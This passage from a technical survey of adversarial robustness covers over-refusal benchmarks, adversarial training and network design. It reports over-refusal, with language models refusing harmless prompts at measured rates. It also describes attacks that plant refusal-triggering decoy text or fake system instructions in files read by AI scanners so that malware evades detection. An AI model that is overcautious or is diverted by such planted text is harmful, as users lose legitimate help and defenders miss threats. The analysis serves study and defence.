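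Traffic won't reveal every false positive, because people whose harmless messages keep getting blocked reword them or leave, and a new model has no traffic yet. Testers can fill these gaps with contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in what makes one of them harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of chatbots' refusals, pairs "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with "kill a person". A model that flags both is probably reacting to the word "kill", and one that allows both has missed the harm. Malware testers can likewise pair a backup program that encrypts a user's files with ransomware that does the same, since the two differ mainly in who holds the key.

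The tester then starts a search from the harmless half of each pair. They produce many variants with edits that are unlikely to add harm, such as rewording a request or changing the names in it, and score each one. Labelers read only the highest-scoring variants. With 10,000 variants and time for 200 labels, they would read the top 200, preferably without seeing the scores, and set aside any they disagree about. The tester can repeat the search from the variants that the labelers confirm are harmless.

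### When the true label changes and the answer doesn't

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true label changes while the model's answer stays the same. This is the reverse of the usual kind, in which the model's answer changes and the true label stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues described such inputs in 2019, with no limit on the size of the change, and looked at whether a layer inside the network still gave the same output. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the idea to the model's final answer and added a budget. An altered input x′ counts if it lies within ε of a correctly classified input x and

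model(x′) = model(x), but label(x′) ≠ label(x)

where the label is the one that people give. The budget keeps the definition from becoming trivial. Without it, any 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every real 8.

The model produces a false positive if it still flags a picture after someone removes the detail that made it harmful, and a false negative if it still passes a harmless picture after someone adds that detail.

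Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which have no harmful class, so their results apply to false alarms only by analogy. For each digit, their program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied some or all of the differences into the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of those who labelled the image agreed on the same new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program's changes succeeded 37% of the time. Changes that one of the researchers made by hand within the same limit succeeded 88% of the time.

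The hardened networks did worse on these images than an undefended one. When the program had turned one digit into another with a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. Both results come from small samples, because most attempts at 0.3 did not change which digit people saw.

Training for larger budgets made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and each increase improved resistance to ordinary attacks but lowered accuracy on the relabelled digits. The damage extended beyond the training budget, even though training at one budget gives little protection against ordinary attacks at a larger one. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

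A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't prevent these errors. Zhang and colleagues built a network with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program made within that limit, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but some of the changes it covers turn one digit into another, and for those it guarantees the wrong answer.

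The cause is the distance measure. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal ℓ2 size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One adds noise that people barely notice, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A perturbation budget large enough to allow the noise also allows the pineapple. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped somewhat, but networks trained that way for large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

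It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, where the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off once networks can withstand larger changes, and they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about small colour photographs. Developers should therefore show people some of the largest changes a budget permits before training a model to ignore them.

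Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared hardened models with people on more realistic images. They used four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and searched an image generator's output for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently put into different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85.0% of the time.

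The average for the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers behind each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each participant's choice. The figures therefore show only that none of the four was much closer to human judgement than the others. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are a fairer measure. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy were not noticeably closer to people.

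Reznik and colleagues tested no undefended classifiers, so their study can't show whether hardening caused the mismatch. The training was also meant to cover only small alterations of photographs, and the pictures weren't of that kind. Still, the study is evidence that robust accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's categories match people's. Testers have to measure false alarms on unusual harmless inputs directly.

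### Measuring over-refusal in language models

Researchers test chatbots for false positives by asking harmless questions that sound harmful and counting the refusals. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 such questions by hand for XSTest, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. The researchers slightly edited these questions to produce 200 clearly unsafe ones as contrasts. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

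Röttger and colleagues also read the answers themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model refuses but also answers. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings such as games, even though it usually recognised the setting. The researchers blame oversensitivity to particular words.

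Newer models soon did well on XSTest, and writing thousands of such questions by hand is slow. Models also refuse very few prompts taken at random from existing collections. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests that were meant to be harmless but still sound risky. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, which left about 80,000. A smaller set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains roughly 1,000 of these that at least three leading models refused.

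Compared with expert labels, the vote let through 16% of harmful prompts and threw out 4% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 rewritten prompts are still harmful, 16 stay in the set alongside 864 harmless ones, so 1.8% of the set is mislabelled. That hardly matters for a model that refuses 40% of the prompts, but it could explain most of the refusals of a model that refuses 2%. The mislabelled share is probably higher in the hard set, because it contains only prompts that models refused, and models refuse harmful prompts more often. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) deals with this by using 962 OR-Bench prompts that people had filtered by hand.

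Recent results vary widely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from several public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) measures refusals of research prompts, and *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) counts refusals in a test of laboratory reasoning.

| Prompts | Model | Refused or blocked | Source |
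|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Six models | 0.4–2.8% | Jordan |
| FalseReject, a newer over-refusal set | The same six | 15.2–45.2% | Jordan |
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | Jordan |
| 1,490 laboratory requests | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% | *BenchBench-Protocol* |
| The same requests | Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models | 0% | *BenchBench-Protocol* |
| Benign biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | *RefusalBench* |

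The last figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused at most 0.6% of the full set, which also includes borderline prompts. But Amazon's model refused 86.7% of the same set under a different framing, so testing only one framing can give a very misleading rate.

Refusals are much rarer on the benign requests in Anthropic's own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on those tests, gives rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are consistent with the table, since test sets like OR-Bench-Hard-1K consist of prompts chosen because models refuse them. Rates on such sets are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a model will refuse an ordinary user.

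A refusal can also come from a guard classifier rather than the model. Jordan attributes 17.4 points of Opus 5's 23.6% refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard-1K to blocks by the provider's classifier and only 6.2 to refusals that the model wrote. This helps explain why Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, yet Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text. All 3,696 refusals by providers in that test came from four Claude models, and 99.4% of them included a notice about prohibited cyber content. Some of the items may have warranted refusal, so these refusals may not all be false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers for its later model Fable 5.1 will still block some benign uses, though fewer than they did when Fable 5 came out. On *GlobeBench*, Fable 5 refused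 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%.

False alarms on this scale also distort other measurements. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 failed 258 questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and that three other models all answered 215 of those questions correctly. On every test where Fable 5 often refused, it moved from last place among the four models to first when only the questions it answered were counted.

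An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the benign ones overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

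Researchers disagree about whether fewer false alarms must mean more misses. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful content. The results differ partly because the first study counted refusals of harmful prompts and the second counted harmful answers, so a model that answers a harmful prompt with safe advice counts as a miss only in the first. The later study also includes models that did well or badly on both measures. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while the figures for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%.

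A model can have low rates of both errors, but a quick fix to an existing model often reduces one and increases the other. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful prompts and about 55% more harmless ones. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

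### False alarms caused on purpose

These false alarms are accidents, but an attacker may also want to cause them. One target is image matching, in which a service reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal pictures. The hash has to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and because it is short, many unrelated pictures share each possible value. An attacker who can run the hash function could alter a harmless photograph until its hash matches one on the list, then send it to someone to get them reported. A reviewer who checked the picture before the service acted would see the mistake, so the attack mainly threatens services that act automatically or have too few reviewers.

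Nobody has time to check what a driving system detects before it reacts. If someone projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, a system that relies only on a camera might brake for it. This would be a false alarm because the road is clear, and it would be dangerous if another car were following closely. The system could use a depth sensor to tell a flat image from a solid body.

Attackers can also use a language model's safeguards to deny service to other people. If they put text that triggers a refusal into a shared document or web page, the model may refuse to summarise it for anyone who asks, even though the request is harmless. The attacker only needs a way to get the text into something the model will read, not access to the victim's account.

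Attackers recently tried to use this kind of refusal to keep malware from being detected. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET on 10 September 2026, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install a program that downloads further malware. The attackers had put a decoy request for weapons instructions in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. An AI scanner reading the file was supposed to refuse to continue after seeing the request, before it reached the malicious code.

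The trick uses a false positive from one classifier to cause a false negative in another. The language model's safeguard wrongly flags the input, since nobody using the scanner is asking for weapons instructions. If the scanner then treats the unfinished analysis as a clean result, it misses a malicious file.

ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt and gives no evidence that it stopped a scanner, but the comment suggests that the group expected its target to use one. Other attackers have tried similar methods. WeLiveSecurity cites the security company Socket, which found malicious Python packages containing fake system instructions and text meant to trigger safety policies. Another package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the harmful part.

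Whether such a trick works depends largely on what the scanner does after a refusal. If a person reviews every file the scanner couldn't finish, the decoy makes the malware more conspicuous, because ordinary software rarely contains requests for weapons instructions. A test of an AI scanner should therefore include malicious files with text that triggers refusals, and count a miss whenever one is marked clean.

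## Training the model on adversarial inputs

Adding inputs that fool a model to its training data, with their correct labels, achieves little if done only once. Retraining changes the weights, and an attacker can search the new model for new errors in the same way. Adversarial training therefore repeats the search throughout training. Each time an image is used, a program looks for the altered version that most increases the current model's error, and the model learns from that version.

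### One training step

Madry and colleagues stated the aim as a single formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces.

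Suppose a training batch includes a photograph of a cat, and the model gives the label "cat" a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. The program adds a random change within the budget to the photograph, then runs projected gradient descent with the weights frozen. After a few steps, the probability of "cat" has dropped to 20% and the loss has risen to 1.61. The program does the same to every other image in the batch and keeps all the original labels. It then updates the weights once to lower the average loss on the altered images, and discards those images. The model will have changed by the next time the photograph comes up, so the program has to run a new attack on it.

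This method could fail in two ways. First, the attack could get stuck and miss much worse alterations nearby. To check, Madry and colleagues attacked each of five images per dataset from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at different altered images with similar losses, which suggests that one run per image is usually enough. Second, a weight change that lowers the loss on the current altered images might not lower the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

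A network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by a seven-step attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. With standard training, the same design correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

For a detector, the formula covers both false positives and false negatives. The attack changes each input to raise the model's loss on that input's label, so it pushes the model towards classifying harmful inputs as harmless and harmless inputs as harmful. If a developer attacks only the harmful inputs, the model is trained only against false negatives and may learn to flag more inputs of both kinds. The formula also assumes that no permitted change alters an input's true label, which was false for the relabelled digits in the previous section.

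### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a model makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural errors are images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, gives each group its own term:

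minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ], with x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) is the model's output for the unaltered image. The first term is small when the model labels that image correctly. The second is small when the model gives nearly the same output for the altered image x′ as for the original, whether or not that output is correct. The weight 1/λ, which later papers usually call β, sets how much the second term counts.

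Raising the weight increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the tradeoff worsens as the weight grows. With a small network on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only another 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the task is easier.

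With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES correctly classified 84.9% of unaltered photographs and 56.6% of attacked ones. In the formula, that is 15.1% natural error plus 28.3% boundary error. In the TRADES paper's comparison, the original method had 12.7% natural error and 40.3% boundary error, so TRADES had somewhat more natural error but much less boundary error. Both methods were tested with a 20-step gradient attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower their accuracy on attacked photographs.

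### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary update takes one forward and backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another, so training with ten attack steps takes about eleven passes per update.

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, report timings that fit this count well. One run through the CIFAR-10 training images took 11.0 seconds with a single attack step (two passes per update) and 59.1 seconds with ten steps (eleven passes). The ten-step run took 5.4 times as long, close to the 5.5 expected from the number of passes. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown at ninefold. This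 figure may be lower because an attack step needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights, which saves some computation.

A tenfold increase in computation is manageable when training on small photographs, but it is much harder to accept for a model that already takes months to train. Researchers have therefore tried hard to use only a single attack step.

### Sudden collapse

Single-step training can fail completely with little warning, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from experiments by Lin and colleagues, who trained and tested each model at the same budget.

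| Training method | Seconds per run through the data | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM (one step from a random start) | 11.0 | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (one step, more random noise) | 11.0 | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% |
| N-AAER (N-FGSM with an added penalty) | 11.2 | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% |
| GradAlign (one step, smoother loss) | 36.1 | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% |
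| Ten-step projected gradient descent | 59.1 | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the fastest method produces models nearly as robust as ten-step training does, in a fifth of the time, but at 12/255 it provides no useful robustness.

This happens because a single-step attack tests only one point within the budget, the one that a full step along the gradient reaches. Training can lower the loss there by distorting the model's scores so that the step no longer produces an image that fools the model, while other altered images within the budget still do. Lin and colleagues saw early signs of this in what they call abnormal adversarial examples, images on which the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it. A few appeared before the collapse, and training on them distorted the model further, which produced more of them. In a run with a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy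 dropped from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates.

Leaving the abnormal examples out of training only postponed the collapse. N-AAER prevents it by penalising their number and their effect on the model's scores, which takes 0.2 extra seconds. The table also shows that plain N-FGSM does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 without a penalty, but it broke down in a harsher test with a budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs sorted into 100 classes. GradAlign avoids sudden bends in the loss around each image but needs a second backward pass, which uses up much of the time saved by taking a single step.

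A budget of 8/255 is not always safe either. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy also fell to zero there when Lin and colleagues used a bigger network, and again when they kept the small network but trained it for 200 passes through the data instead of 30. The long-trained model was right on 91.2% of unaltered images, so it would have looked like an improvement on an ordinary accuracy test. Training with two attack steps can also fail. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, two-step training at 12/255 left a robust accuracy of 0.02%. Anyone who trains with few steps should periodically run a long multi-step attack during training, and keep a copy of the model from before any collapse.

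### Robust overfitting

Training on multi-step attacks has a problem that develops more slowly. Training usually begins with large weight changes and makes them smaller at set times. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust accuracy on the test images tends to peak right after the first reduction, then fall significantly as training continues. In its example, a small network trained with ten-step attacks was most robust just after the hundredth pass through the data and got worse from there.

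Lin and colleagues report that a model trained with N-FGSM had 47.9% accuracy against a strong gradient attack after 30 passes through the training data, but only 37.0% after 200. Its clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.3% over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training and lost about eleven points of accuracy under attack. The usual remedy is to attack a set of held-out images during training and keep the version of the model that does best on them.

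Researchers have not settled whether robust overfitting and sudden collapse have the same cause. Lin and colleagues treat sudden collapse as a separate phenomenon because remedies for robust overfitting did not prevent it. In a later thesis, Lin attributes both, along with ordinary overfitting, to networks memorising particular training patterns too thoroughly. The two positions are compatible, since the same tendency may need different remedies in different settings.

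### Attacks that the training left out

How well adversarial training protects against a new attack depends on how that attack differs from the ones used in training. Changing only the search method, within the same perturbation limit, gains an attacker little against a model trained on multi-step attacks. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, about the same as under an attack that used its training loss. They conjectured that a model able to withstand projected gradient descent would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Against the better adversarially trained models, AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy by only a few points more than projected gradient descent does.

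Training on changes up to a certain size may not protect a model against larger ones. The digit network that Madry and colleagues trained for changes of up to 0.3 kept its accuracy up to that limit but abruptly lost it just beyond. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns more generally that training on inputs generated by particular attacks can make a model overfit to those types of attack, and recommends testing with several attacks combined.

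Training on small pixel changes probably won't teach a phishing detector to cope with a cropped logo or a missing company name. To harden the detector against such tricks, a developer has to add them to the inner search, so that it looks for the worst crop or blur as well as the worst pattern of pixels. The min–max formula allows this because the permitted changes can be any set. But it is hard to write a search that stays within the set and is fast enough to run on every training example.

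### More data and more computation

Adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Generated images have worked surprisingly well as extra training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They specified the class of each image, so each came with a label. For their smaller experiments, they generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Real photographs made up 20% to 30% of the training images, and the rest were generated.

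| Training on CIFAR-10, same network design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million from an older generator (2021) | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million from a newer generator | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million from the newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows are other groups' results, and their training differed in other ways too, so the generated images don't explain all of the gains. Even so, training on a million images from the newer generator worked nearly as well as training on 100 million from the older one, although people can't see any difference in quality. The generator had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so the gains required no new photographs. Wang and colleagues also report that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting, which makes sense if the overfitting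 comes from training on the same few images too often.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million images from generators of differing quality, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect generated images, one of these is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects E, so the predicted loss levels off, at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

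The formulas showed that earlier record holders had divided their computation badly between network size and data. A better division matched the previous record with 20% less computation. With more computation and 300 million generated images, the best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but beyond that point additional computation improves accuracy very little. The researchers estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the little over 10²¹ used for their record network. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

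Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the attacked test set, which puts human performance at about 90%. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. If the estimate is right, more than a third of the network's failures under attack weren't really errors. So even changes within the usual budget can apparently alter what these tiny images show, at least when the attacker optimises against a robust network.

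I would not lean too heavily on the two figures of 90% agreeing.

 The human study was small, and the formulas extrapolate from networks that scored 74% at best, so the match may be partly luck.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on RobustBench, for a network of the same design as Bartoldson's but modified after training (see the next section). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's own network first. Bunzel reports that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Results outside the ranking suggest that further gains are possible. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from training classifiers to imitate a diffusion model's internal representations as well as to learn from the images it generates.

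The size of the network matters as well as the data. When Madry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task without the attack. A boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes, and a small network can't represent it.

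### The price in ordinary errors

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not what a standard model would have achieved. In July 2026, Bunzel added this baseline for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. One comparison is with the best standard model on the same dataset. Another is with a standard model of the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The gaps in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

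| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The gap to the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because some of the best standard models have better architectures or learned from huge outside collections of images. The architecture-matched figures are also imperfect, because 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. Nobody had published a standard accuracy for those exact designs. For example, many robust models use a large network called WideResNet-70-16, but the study compares them with the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

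The approximate matches for CIFAR-100 seem to contain a mistake. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which the study lists as 20.21 points below its match. That implies the match has a standard accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure the study gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10, a network of the same family, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than 6 points. The exact matches are therefore more trustworthy, although ten models is a small sample.

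Differences in accuracy also understate the harm of adversarial training to someone who has to deal with the errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so it gets 6.4% of ordinary images wrong, while the best standard model gets 0.5% wrong. In 10,000 images that is 640 errors against 50, nearly thirteen times as many. WideResNet-40-8 with standard training makes 466 errors, and the robust model makes 37% more than that. The first comparison matters to an operator choosing between finished models. The second is closer to the effect of the training itself, but probably understates it, because a standard network as large as the robust one might well make fewer than 466 errors.

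None of these tests involves a detector or separates misses from false alarms, but their results can still illustrate the risk. The hypothetical hardened model in the first section caught more harmful inputs while its false alarms stayed at 5,000 a day. If hardening raised errors on harmless inputs by 37%, there would be 6,850 false alarms a day, and a thirteenfold rise would mean about 64,000. A developer who hardens a detector should therefore measure its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic before and after.

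### Why accuracy falls, and whether it has to

One explanation is that standard models get part of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) argues this with an artificial example.

Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart. One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and points to the right class 90% of the time. There are also 100 weak features, each of which averages 0.25 in the direction of the right class but varies randomly by about 1. A single weak feature is right only 60% of the time, but the average of all 100 is right 99.4% of the time because the random variation mostly cancels. Standard training will produce a classifier that relies on the weak features. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5, the attacker can shift the weak features' average from 0.25 in the direction of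 the right class to 0.25 in the direction of the wrong one, and this classifier will be right only 0.6% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Without an attack, this more robust classifier is 9.4 percentage points less accurate than the one that relies on the weak features.

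Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that real photographs contain weak features of this kind, patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. On this view, a standard network whose answer changes because of a faint pattern is using real evidence that is easy to forge, not malfunctioning, and adversarial training stops it from using that evidence.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a starker example. They cut a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that knows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier is wrong every time under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both cases, and so it counts as the more robust of the two. I find this example less telling than the first,

 
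because moving a point into the next stripe changes its true class. The fault lies in a budget that is too large for the data.

Both examples assume a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data. Real models learn from limited samples, which may cause part of their loss of accuracy, and the results of Wang and colleagues are good evidence that it does. The network trained with 50 million generated images had clean accuracy 8 points higher, and robust accuracy more than 13 points higher, than the one trained without any. If robustness and accuracy were strictly opposed, extra data that improved one would have harmed the other.

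*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) first uses a standard model, which is more accurate than a robust one, to label a large number of extra inputs. The robust model then trains on both the real labels and the standard model's labels, with a TRADES-style penalty for changing its answer under attack. This directly rewards the robust model for agreeing with the standard one on ordinary inputs. A related approach, MixedNUTS, mixes the answers of a standard and a robust classifier. Its 4.3-point gap to the best standard model is the smallest of all 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison.

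The gap has also narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 trailed the best standard model of the time by 25 points on average, and those published in 2024 trailed by just under 14, according to Bunzel's figures. Better architectures account for some of the improvement. Two robust models outperform their matched standard models by about 0.4 points each, though the ImageNet baselines were trained with an older recipe that newer recipes have surpassed.

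The trade-off is partly due to a shortage of data, which developers can address, but part of it may be a real conflict that they can't fix. Nobody yet knows how large that conflict is for photographs. For a developer deciding today, the exact-match figures of 4 to 14 points are a better guide than either theory. The drop is largest where there are many classes and few examples of each.

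## Network designs that are harder to fool

Adversarial training changes the data a network learns from but not its design. To find out how much the design matters, researchers have to train two designs on the same images with the same method and attack both in the same way. But in many published comparisons, the new design also gets more data, longer training or better-chosen settings.

Most comparisons involve convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The responses of one filter form a channel. The layers are grouped into stages, and the image usually shrinks from one stage to the next. A stage's depth is the number of layer blocks it contains, and its width is the number of channels.

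### Rebuilding a convolutional network

In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues changed four parts of ResNet-50, a common network with about 26 million weights. They kept the number of weights nearly constant, trained every version on ImageNet with the same fast form of adversarial training, and attacked each one with ten steps of projected gradient descent at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

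Depth and width compete when the number of weights is fixed. The researchers measured the balance between them as

width–depth ratio = average of (width / depth) over all stages except the last

The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks. Dividing channels by blocks gives ratios of about 21, 32 and 43, which average 32. Peng and colleagues trained randomly generated networks with three to six stages and found that the most robust ones had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned network is much deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, with 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, for an average ratio of about 9. The average omits the last stage because earlier work had found that shrinking that stage helps, apparently by limiting how fast the network's output can change (the next section covers such limits). The preferred range for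 the other stages is empirical and has no comparable explanation.

The stem is the part of the network that first shrinks the image. Vision transformers usually cut the image into separate squares, while convolutional stems use filters whose positions overlap. To test whether the overlap mattered, the researchers moved a 4-by-4-pixel filter across the image in steps of 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels. Robust accuracy rose with each smaller step, from 31.7% with no overlap to 33.2% with the most. ResNet-50's own stem reached only 30.6%, although its filters overlap. It shrinks the image twice in quick succession, and delaying the second reduction raised robust accuracy to 33.1%.

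A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network, and uses the output to strengthen some channels and weaken others. Huang and colleagues had found that the block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it added 2 points. Peng and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the size of the small network, which had a sixteenth as many units as channels in Huang's study and a quarter as many in theirs. Larger versions of the small network worked better in their tests, but the block became harmful only when that network had less than a thirty-second as many units as channels, so size alone doesn't explain the earlier result.

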